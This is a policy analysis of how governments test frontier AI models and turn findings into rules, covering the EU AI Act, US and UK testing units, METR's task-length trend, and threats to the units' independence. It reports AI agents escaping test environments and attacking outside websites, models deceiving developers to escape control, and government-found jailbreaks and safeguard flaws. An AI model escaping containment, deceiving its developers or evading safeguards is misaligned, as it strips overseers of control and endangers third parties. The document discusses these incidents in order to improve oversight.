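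The schedule also depends on the model staying the same. If the developer sends a new version on day 20, the testers can repeat the automated tests within a few days, but they won't have time to spend another week reading transcripts. They will have to report that most of their findings are about a version that will never go on sale.

Some work can't be done in thirty days. An uplift study with real novices could take months, and building a new test takes even longer. METR's assessment at Anthropic took 11 weeks, so it would barely have fitted into the 90 days of the rejected draft. Thirty days are enough to apply existing tests and check one round of repairs. To learn more, a regulator has to start during development, as Hungary proposes, or continue after release, as the May agreements allow.

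A formal EU case would take more time even after the tests were over. The Commission must give a company at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. Urgent temporary orders are the only EU measure that could plausibly work on the timescale of a product launch.

### Asking or compelling

Governments first gained access to models through voluntary agreements. The Decoder reported that in the spring of 2026, Britain's AISI was able to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, while European authorities had very little insight into it. This shows that a company may give access to a government body that cannot punish it. It doesn't show that compulsion works badly, because the EU's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect. Companies that cooperate willingly also tend to be more helpful, since their engineers can explain a confusing result in minutes.

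Anthropic later gave AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, which shows how easily access can end. A few days after that, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but AISI could do nothing about the first. A developer is also most likely to refuse access when it expects a bad result or is racing a competitor, which is when a test would be most useful.

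Selective disclosure is harder for a regulator to detect than refusal. A company can offer only the models it is confident about, or supply records only from weeks when little went wrong. Because its investigators had the skill to check, METR noticed that OpenAI's first set of transcripts was incomplete. Legal powers don't prevent selective disclosure, but a company that sends the Commission a misleading answer risks a fine, while one that misleads a voluntary partner mostly risks its reputation.

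Compulsion also has drawbacks. Officials have to write a request that will survive a legal challenge, and the company has reason to provide only what the request specifies. The AI Act lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" about a company's internal tests and safeguards before it demands access. A company that knows the office can compel it has a reason to cooperate at that stage. This seems better than relying on consent or compulsion alone, provided the office has enough skilled people to make the threat credible. The American unit can hold the same conversation, but it cannot compel a company that refuses.

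### Trade secrets and security

Companies sometimes have good reasons to refuse access. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of an enormous investment, and the developer can't undo the theft. Each computer that holds a copy gives thieves another target. A version with reduced safeguards is more dangerous, because a thief would have no filter to break. Records can also be valuable to competitors, which is why Anthropic redacted METR's report.

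Both governments try to limit these drawbacks. The June order allows access only with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against misuse by insiders. In the EU, outside experts must keep company secrets and follow security procedures. The Commission must also consider an expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, and a developer can object to an expert it considers biased. These precautions exclude some of the few people qualified to do the work, but without such precautions a company could reasonably fear that its secrets would reach a competitor.

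Under an EU rule, the Commission can make a company switch off the logs that record what officials do with its model, so that the company can't see the test questions and train the model to pass them. But companies also use such logs to notice when someone is copying weights or misusing an unprotected model. As a compromise, an independent party could keep the logs sealed and open them only if there are signs of theft.

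Testers can avoid moving the weights by working on the developer's computers. In March 2026 CAISI began working with the non-profit organisation OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. For most tests, leaving the model where it is will be cheaper and safer. But the government can't safely run tests that contain weapons secrets on a company's machines. For those, the developer has to allow its model to be moved into a classified setting and trust the government to protect it.

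## Turning findings into rules and revising them

Testers with good access can find a weakness in a model, but a company's duties stay the same until someone with legal authority changes them. Suppose AI Office staff discover that a common test of chemical-weapons knowledge produces misleadingly low scores, because developers usually give a model ten attempts at each task and models succeed twice as often with 100. The obvious remedy is to require 100 attempts, but the finding has to get through six steps before that becomes a duty, and someone can stop it at each one.

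| Step | What happens in the example | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Staff compare scores after 10 and 100 attempts | A developer that limits access, or a manager who needs the staff for casework |
| Replication | A second team repeats the comparison on other models, using its own tasks | Developers, if the team needs unreleased models |
| Relevance | Officials decide whether a real attacker would make 100 attempts | Policy staff and their superiors |
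| Legal instrument | Lawyers find a text that somebody has the power to change | The Commission, lawmakers or companies, depending on the text |
| Notice | Companies comment on a draft and get time to adapt | Companies, by lobbying or going to court |
| Review | The requirement lapses on a set date unless officials renew it | Anyone who prefers the old rule, if the date isn't binding |

If officials skip replication because a finding looks urgent, and the difference turns out to come from a fault in one team's scoring software, every developer will pay for ten times as much testing with no benefit.

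The decision about relevance is the easiest to neglect because nobody has to announce it. Busy policy staff can receive a researcher's report and neither reject the finding nor act on it. The FAA, for example, kept its old guidance even though it had studies of slow pilot reactions. An agency can reduce this risk by requiring its policy staff to answer each finding in writing within a set time, even if they decide to do nothing.

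EU law has a deadline of this kind for alerts from the AI Office's scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) requires more than half of the panel's members to support an alert, or 31 people when all 60 seats are filled. Once the AI Office has all the information it asks for, it has two weeks to open an investigation or close the alert. A panel member who wants to see a company's documents needs the backing of a third of the panel, and the office can still refuse. The regulation provides pay for tasks the office requests, but not for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative.

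An alert concerns a particular model. It can lead the Commission to investigate a company, or to apply the stricter duties to a model below the computing threshold, but it can't change how every developer has to test. A finding about the number of attempts would reach the office as ordinary advice, with no deadline for a reply. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, the panel's work includes advising on evaluation methods, and it held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

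### Comparing the instruments

The choice of legal instrument determines who has to agree, how long the change takes and whom it binds.

| Instrument | Who decides | Time needed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The European Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Eight months for the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, over three years for the Act itself | Binds everyone it covers |
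| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting, then three to six months | Binding, but only on points the statute lists |
| Code of practice | Independent experts draft it with companies and others, and the AI Office oversees the process | About nine months for the first version | Gives signatories a way to show compliance |
| Guidance | The Commission | Weeks or months | Explains how the Commission reads the law, though courts can disagree |
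| Technical standard | Standards bodies, at the Commission's request | More than three years for the first one under the AI Act | Voluntary, but the law presumes that those who follow it comply |
| Licence condition | A licensing authority | Possibly days, for one company in an emergency | Binds the licence holder, but neither the EU nor the US licenses frontier models |

The Commission has a delegated power to change the 10²⁵ computing threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and to add benchmarks and other indicators. Under Article 97, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission consults experts from the member states before adopting a change. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can also take the power away at any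 time.

A new threshold could therefore become law within a year. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to exceed the existing one within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to making one, and any delay in starting the procedure delays the new threshold.

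Article 51 lets the Commission change which models face the stricter duties, but not how developers test them, so a requirement for 100 attempts would have to go elsewhere, most likely in the code of practice for general-purpose models. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* counts more than twenty signatories to the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, where officials could present the finding. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

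The Act would still require Meta to use state-of-the-art evaluations. If enough researchers accept that ten attempts are too few, the AI Office can argue that a ten-attempt test no longer meets that requirement. But a company may not learn that its test may fall short until the office challenges its results.

Technical standards would give companies more certainty, but they have been slow to arrive. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI systems. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on how companies manage quality, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, and pointed companies to the code of practice instead. Signing the code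 does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard does.

California reviews its law more regularly, but the agency that reviews it has less power to change it. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. Changing the definitions requires the legislature to pass a bill and the governor to sign it.

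### Starting with principles

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that governments begin with broad principles and add detailed rules as they learn. Rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles and tell companies what to expect, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. While the principles are in force, the paper recommends that regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply them, and that governments urgently build up regulators' capacity.

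The recommendation depends on seven assumptions. Two are that risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that many safety practices are new. Three are about developers: they are best placed to improve those practices, their incentives nevertheless don't match the public interest, and they can cope with regulatory uncertainty. The last two are that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules from the start.

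The assumption about regulators' judgement is the most doubtful. Officials can enforce a 100-attempt rule just by counting, but to enforce a principle they have to know that the number of attempts matters. Without officials who know this, each developer decides what is safe enough. A government that starts with principles therefore needs researchers sooner than one that starts with rules, which may be why the proposal calls capacity-building urgent.

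The right amount of detail also differs between duties. Schuett and colleagues think governments can already be quite specific about what information developers must report. Security requirements should be moderately specific, because national security experts know a great deal about protecting secrets but less about attacks peculiar to AI. A duty to do safety research should stay general, since researchers disagree about which work matters most. The right amount of detail can also vary within one duty. A rule on reporting ordinary software flaws can copy established schemes that reward people for finding bugs, but no one is sure how to repair many of the flaws peculiar to AI models.

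Safety cases could connect the principles to later rules. Suppose the law simply forbids releasing a model that gives a novice substantial help with chemical weapons:

1. Each developer submits a safety case explaining why its model meets the principle.
2. The regulator compares the cases and notices that four developers tested with 100 attempts and two with ten.
3. Its researchers run both versions of the test and confirm that the number of attempts changes the result.
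4. The regulator tells all six developers that it will no longer accept a case based on ten attempts.
5. If the finding holds for the next generation of models, the regulator writes the minimum into a rule, with an expiry date.

By the fifth step, the companies have had warning and most already comply. The method is weakest when all six developers make the same mistake, because their safety cases will agree with one another. The regulator has to find such errors through its own tests and through incident reports. When it rejects a company's argument, it also needs to tell the other companies why without exposing that company's trade secrets.

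Regulators can also start with a strict rule and loosen it later. American nuclear regulators began with a detailed rule on emergency cooling, based on pessimistic assumptions, and allowed more flexible methods after their experiments. That order makes sense when a mistake could be catastrophic and officials can identify a cautious limit. Officials often can't identify one for frontier models, because nobody knows which test score would be cautious enough.

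### How quickly a rule goes out of date

In November 2026 METR reported that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and uses the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If the trend continues, the growth over any period is:

growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

That gives a factor of 1.8 in three months, about 10 in a year and about 100 in two years. Suppose a regulator designs its tests when the best models can complete eight-hour tasks. By the next review, the best models would complete tasks of about 14 hours if reviews are quarterly, 81 hours (two working weeks) if they are yearly, and about 20 working weeks if they are every two years.

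These figures assume that the new rule takes effect on the day of the review. In practice, the evidence keeps ageing while lawyers draft and lawmakers deliberate. By the time a new rule replaces the old one, the evidence behind the old rule is as old as the review interval plus the time needed to change the law. The table compares no delay with a delay of three months for an unopposed delegated act, excluding drafting time, and eight months for the 2026 statute.

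| Time between reviews | No delay | Three-month delay | Eight-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 8.3 times |
| One year | 10 times | 18 times | 47 times |
| Two years | 102 times | 181 times | 474 times |

A regulator that reviews its rules every three months but needs a statute to change them does only slightly better than one that reviews them yearly and can change them at once. California's yearly review comes with no power to amend, so it is less useful than it sounds. Quarterly reviews are worthwhile mainly for texts that officials can change quickly, such as guidance or a list of accepted tests.

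The larger numbers deserve little trust. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the results are weaker evidence about chemistry. A model that succeeds half the time may be useless for work that allows no mistakes, though an attacker who can keep trying may need much less reliability. Longer tasks also aren't always more dangerous. The trend may change. In early 2025, METR estimated that the length of tasks models could complete doubled about every seven months, which would multiply it by 3.3 in a year and 11 in two. Extending the newer rate for two years gives task lengths that existing tests can barely measure.

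A July 2026 EU action plan, published by the Council of the EU, cites AISI's finding that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can handle has been doubling over months, not years. A two-year revision cycle looks too slow for rules that rely on measurements of such abilities, even at the older rate.

### The exemption for testing before release

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that Article 2(8) of the AI Act may need changing. The article, quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. This spares researchers regulatory paperwork for experiments that stay in the laboratory. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but lawmakers did not make clear whether that phrase includes a test that reaches the real world by accident.

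Lawyers disagree about the answer. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports the view that the exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but might not have to report future ones.

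The fastest remedy would be guidance on how the Commission reads the exemption. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". A court might also reject a broad reading. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and no one intended OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

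The code of practice could add a commitment to secure test environments and report any escape. Most leading developers have signed the code, so this would cover much of the risk. But if the Act does not apply to testing, the AI Office would have trouble penalising a signatory that broke the commitment.

Changing the exemption itself requires a statute, because the Commission's delegated powers don't extend to Article 2(8). The finding has already passed some of the six steps. The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic are a kind of replication, and by early September OpenAI's models had targeted a German website in another incident. The finding's relevance is still an open question. The scientific panel has discussed the incidents, and the Commission has consulted the EU's cybersecurity agency. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including how many incidents had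 occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The next step would be a Commission proposal, which Parliament and the Council could amend or reject. The EU had just amended the same law when the attack became public. The Commission proposed those amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) records that Parliament adopted them on 16 June 2026 and the Council endorsed them on 29 June. They appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's disclosure. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, Article 2 has a new paragraph about overlapping product rules, but the testing exemption is unchanged.

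At the same pace, a proposal in mid-January 2027 would reach the Official Journal in mid-September, 14 months after the attack. On METR's trend, the length of tasks that models can complete would have grown about 15-fold by then. Companies would also need time to prepare before the new duties applied. The Omnibus does show that lawmakers can respond to new harms. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites technological and social developments as grounds for banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

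A good amendment would probably keep the exemption for most research, such as a university student training a small model. It could apply only to models above the computing threshold, and require their developers to contain tests securely and report escapes. It would also need to explain how it applies to tests on American computers, because the Act covers foreign developers on the basis that they sell in Europe. It should include a review date, by which time officials would have reports of actual escapes to learn from.

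Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, doubts that a wider law would help much. He told MLex that the AI Office can only impose fines and can't restrict models. He is wrong about the law, since Article 93 allows the Commission to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. His practical objection is stronger, because a model may remain available online after the Commission bans it.

American states have a similar gap. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable "critical safety incident" the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as injury or large financial damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic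 risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Without a report, which the law doesn't require, an official may be unable to tell whether a model deceived anyone.

One proposal is to give an agency a narrow power to revise what companies must report. California's yearly review won't automatically lead to such revisions, because the Department of Technology doesn't have to review the definition of a reportable incident. A delegated power like the one the Commission has over its threshold would let officials add escapes from testing to that definition without waiting for the legislature.

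### What government research has changed

Research by government bodies has led companies to repair safeguards. The clearest published cases come from the companies:

| Finding | What changed |
|---|---|
| In July 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Combined with another trick, they let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using about half the time. | OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. |
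| In 2025 AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways round its safeguards against biological misuse. | OpenAI said some of them led it to change its software, retrain filters or alter how it enforced its policies. |
| British and American government testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, in Anthropic's system. | Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards instead of patching that one method. |

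In each case, someone in government found a specific weakness and a developer made a specific change. The companies' accounts are imperfect evidence because both companies benefit from appearing cooperative and might have found some of the flaws themselves. Neither described postponing a release because of the findings. But the published cases probably leave out many private repairs, since a developer gains little by announcing a weakness it fixed before launch.

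These cases support the claim that public researchers can improve safeguards without legal power. They are weaker evidence for joining regulation to research, because no rule changed. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but its competitors had no new duty to look for similar flaws in their own products.

Research has also informed policy without changing a duty. The EU action plan cited AISI's work on task length as evidence that cyber risks were growing, but the citation doesn't show that officials would have decided differently without that work. The AI Office is harder to assess because it both studies the models and helps write the rules. On 16 November 2026, it gave an advisory forum a survey of capabilities, incidents and automated AI research. If the code of practice changes next year, outsiders may not be able to tell whether that survey, lobbying or a newspaper story caused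 the change.

Counts of activity are even less informative. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by September. Either body could double its count without making any model safer. Regulators could make their research easier to judge by keeping a public register of findings. Each entry would list the date, whether another team had repeated the result, and what officials decided and why. Regulators could publish the date immediately but withhold details that would help an attacker until the flaw was fixed. The public could then see if a regulator had many findings but had made no decisions, and the regulator would have to explain why.

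### Can companies plan?

Companies can fairly object to frequent revision. A developer might design a year-long training programme around one set of requirements and face another at the end. The developer might also delay a useful product, or spend money on tests that the regulator is about to abandon. Large developers can employ people to follow every draft, while a small one may not notice that a requirement has changed. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle the uncertainty, but this is less plausible for a new company than for Google.

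Leaving rules unchanged can also make planning difficult. Lagodinsky's complaint about legal certainty concerned an old exemption that no one had clarified. The European Parliament and Council said in the Omnibus that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly for that reason. Companies that had prepared for the original date bore costs earlier than they needed to.

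A regulator can reduce the uncertainty by changing some requirements more often than others. The statute would contain the lasting duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities, securing models and reporting incidents. A yearly delegated act could adjust which models those duties cover. The regulator could update the list of accepted tests every three months, on dates that companies know in advance. The EU's AI Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet again in early March, so it already meets about often enough to discuss each update.

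A company that has begun testing a model under one list could finish under that list, unless the regulator has evidence of serious danger. Companies making expensive investments, such as secure data centres, need rules that stay stable for several years. Running more attempts in an automated test mostly takes more computing time, so a few weeks' notice may be enough.

Giving companies notice also creates a safety risk. If METR's trend continues, the length of tasks AI can complete will grow by a factor of 1.8 during three months of notice, before the new test applies. A regulator therefore needs an emergency procedure for dangers that can't wait, and it should have to publish its reasons each time it uses one. Otherwise officials might call every change urgent, and companies would be right to complain that the regulator wasn't following its calendar.

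## Protecting the research from politicians and companies

Research can improve a rule only if the findings reach the rule-makers intact. Politicians can interfere by dismissing the people who run the research, blocking publication or changing whom the staff report to. Companies have less direct means. They choose which data to hand over, hire from the same small group of experts as the government, and can persuade officials to adopt their view of which risks matter.

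Elected governments are entitled to some control over what a public laboratory studies, because they answer to voters for how it spends public money. Ministers can reasonably decide, for example, that it should study cyberattacks before chemical weapons. But if they can also suppress a result that embarrasses them or a company they favour, the public has little reason to trust the results they release.

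### The American unit in 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct its testing unit, then called CAISI. The White House removed him four days into the job, according to Transformer. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives the Commerce Department's account, which is that Burns was still onboarding when the department decided to move in a different direction. The department appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

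Officials could have kept Burns out of tests of Anthropic's models if they had worried that he would favour his former employer. The unit also kept Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety, so it had no general objection to people from leading companies. The political dispute is therefore a more likely explanation than a rule about conflicts of interest, though the department did not give that reason.

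In May the department removed the section of its website describing CAISI's newest testing agreements, and did not explain why. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the president's executive order of 2 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, links the instruction to national security and officials' growing concern that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

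The security concern is serious. Criminals can use a report on how well a model hacks to choose which model to try, and a full account of how testers got past its safeguards is close to a set of instructions. But a summary can leave out those details, so the concern is a better argument for editing reports than for stopping them. Rivalry between agencies may also have contributed, because some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

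Members of both parties objected. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He called the National Security Agency's cybersecurity expertise critical and wanted the agency and CAISI to work together. He argued that publication helps other researchers, and that CAISI had warned American businesses in its reports about weaknesses in Chinese models.

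CAISI also had little influence over that summer's largest decisions. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and CAISI appears to have tested the model in question days before it went offline. Transformer concluded that the tests mattered much less than a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. An official said the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April statement had introduced him simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director, and the department expected to announce a permanent one within weeks.

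Representative Ro Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). In a letter of 13 August, he asked the commerce secretary to explain by 1 September the leadership changes and the blocked reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In one question he cites reports that the White House had ousted both directors, but earlier in the letter he writes that Fall resigned. The evidence of a dismissal is much stronger for Burns than for Fall.

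In November the unit, by then renamed CAISSI, still had no permanent director. On 8 November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the unit's officials now reported informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the unit. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute the unit's findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

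The optimists have a point, since the unit had little influence in the summer. But an informal arrangement makes it hard for Congress to find out who is giving the staff instructions. These reports describe political control over who ran the unit, what it could publish and whom its staff answered to, but none describes anyone changing a test result.

### What the unit published after June

The Associated Press also reported that the unit had stopped publishing its research, but that claim is too broad. NIST's website lists three model assessments that the unit published after the June instruction.

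| Model | Release of the model | Publication of the assessment | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | 16 June | 17 July | General ability, cyberattacks and safeguards |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | 16 July | 23 July, jointly with the UK's AISI | Cyberattacks |
| GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | 14 August | 17 September | Cyberattacks |

The full version of the first, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated 8 July, and CAISI's summary (2026) gives the later release date. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) gives the publication date of the third. The unit has also issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring uplift that is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

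All three models are Chinese. The instruction may have exempted foreign models, or officials may have approved each report separately. The instruction may also have changed less than the headlines suggested, because NIST lists no assessment devoted to an American model since the unit became CAISI in June 2025. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it was apparently keeping most of its findings about American models private before anyone told it to stop publishing.

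Accurate reports can still give a one-sided picture if they cover only foreign models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5 with their safeguards switched off. The assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Readers therefore learn that the Chinese model's safeguards are weak, but not how well the American models' safeguards work.

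Security may be a reason for the difference. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't recall the copies, so users need a warning. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, publishing a weakness before the developer has fixed it mainly helps attackers. That would justify delaying publication until the weakness is fixed, but the reason for delaying it further is much weaker.

The published reports partly support Khanna's complaint. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, included censorship among its main findings. The key findings on GLM-5.2 don't mention it, and the assessment of Kimi K3 covers only cyberattacks. CAISI may have stopped testing for censorship, or it may have kept the results private. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to research the subject and to publish evaluations "as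 appropriate". Keeping the results private might comply with that instruction, but ending the research would not.

### The Environmental Protection Agency's research office

The EPA's Office of Research and Development supplied studies to the officials who write pollution rules. In 2025 the agency formally and openly replaced this independent office with a new unit inside the office of the Administrator, the agency's politically appointed head. By June 2026, an official was saying that the administration's priorities swayed the agency's research (Graham, 2026).

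One official's statement doesn't prove that any particular study came out differently, but the new structure does make interference easier. A scientist might suspect that a chemical the administration wants to allow is more toxic than people think. The administrator who will decide whether to allow it now also oversees the unit that decides whether to fund a study of it. Managers in that unit could guess what the administrator wants and never commission the study, so there would be no finding to suppress.

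The EPA's case also weakens the argument that in-house researchers make a regulator better informed, since they do so only while they can tell its leaders what they don't want to hear. American courts offer some protection, because the EPA has to justify its rules with evidence and opponents can challenge a rule that ignores a relevant study. CAISSI writes no rules, so no such challenge will bring its unpublished findings to light.

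### How companies influence what officials know

A company can achieve regulatory capture by controlling what information officials receive, even if they distrust it. Suppose a developer tests its chemical-weapons filter with 200 attacks in a year, and 20 succeed. It gives the regulator only the records of the last 60, two of which succeeded. The regulator's researchers correctly calculate a failure rate of about 3 per cent, although the rate for the year was 10 per cent. The company can defend its choice, because it improved the filter in the autumn and the later records describe the version on sale. But if the autumn's attackers were also less experienced, the researchers couldn't tell from those 60 records. They would need the other 140 and some knowledge of who ran the attacks.

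Shared staff can have a similar effect even when nobody selects the data. Someone who spent five years at a developer knows which records exist and where problems usually hide, which makes them valuable to a regulator. But they may also see the developer's usual way of testing as the obvious one. If the regulator's other experts have similar careers, they may not question it either.

A regulator that adopts the industry's tests may also adopt its priorities, even if it runs every test itself. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and don't measure how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary with the wording of a request. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so Syphard has an interest in finding fault with existing ones. Curi adds that some evaluation methods grew out of efforts to market new models.

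A unit's official duties can push it in the same direction. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, but CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A unit that defends American companies abroad is in an awkward position when it finds a serious flaw in one of their products. A similar conflict led the US to split up the Atomic Energy Commission.

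### The dispute over METR

In September 2026 Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics had singled out people at METR, which had just investigated the attack on Hugging Face. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. Critics also objected to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a serious danger.

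METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models.

METR's reply on funding rules out the most common kind of dependence, but it does not cover the free computing from OpenAI and free use of Anthropic's models that METR accepted for its investigations. Although METR disclosed both and neither is a fee, an evaluator that will need such help again has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that provide it.

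The reply about timing answers the charge that a board member's spouse was investigating the company. The family connection still matters for future work on OpenAI, and METR could deal with it by assigning someone else. In its reports, METR recorded that OpenAI's first set of transcripts was incomplete and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. These criticisms count against bias, though readers can't know what a different team would have written.

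The objection to effective altruism is about beliefs, which are harder to regulate. People are more likely to look for signs of an AI catastrophe if they think one may happen, and more likely to miss them if they think the danger is exaggerated. A regulator can't exclude everyone with an opinion, but it can include people who disagree with each other and publish enough evidence for others to check the conclusions.

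Some of the critics' alternatives, such as the self-policing the White House favoured, would involve the companies more closely in the testing. A company's employees receive a salary from it and usually own shares in it, which ties them to it more strongly than a former job or a shared philosophy would.

### Which safeguard meets which threat

Establishing a research unit in law mainly protects it from politicians. Ministers can rename, reorganise or close a unit that exists only by executive decision, but they need the legislature's agreement to remove duties set in law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research office exists by statute, so the commission can't replace it as the EPA replaced its own office. The bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June would write CAISSI into law, and Transformer argues that this would at least help insulate it from politics. The protection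 depends on the statute's details, since one that created the unit without mentioning publication would still have allowed the June instruction.

The same bill calls for a study of moving the unit out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with testing for safety. A move could reduce the influence of companies, but the unit would still be under a politically appointed secretary, and the Department of War buys AI from the companies the unit would be testing.

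Fixed terms for directors are also meant to restrain politicians, but recent experience suggests that they are weak on their own. Members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, serve six-year terms, according to the American Institute of Physics. In April 2026 the White House removed all of them on a Friday and gave a reason the following Monday, according to Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026). A term protects a director much better if the law also limits the grounds for dismissal, although American courts may not uphold such limits for executive branch officials. A rule that Congress must be given written reasons before a dismissal would be easier to defend. It would have made the removal of Burns more embarrassing, though perhaps no less likely. The law could also set a deadline for naming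 a successor, since a term doesn't help while the post is empty.

A duty to publish restrains both politicians and companies, because either may want to hide a result. It needs an exception for security, and officials will be tempted to put everything under the exception. Budd's phrase "to the extent possible" would let the officials who stopped publication decide what was possible. A stricter duty could work as follows:

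1. Within a week of finishing a test, the unit lists the model, the date and the general subject in a public log. Models that are still secret go on the list when they are released.
2. Within 60 days, it publishes a summary of the result.
3. An official who wants to withhold something identifies the passage and writes down the harm that publication would cause.
4. A reviewer with security clearance, who does not report to that official, accepts or rejects the reason.
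5. The exception lapses after six months unless the reviewer renews it.

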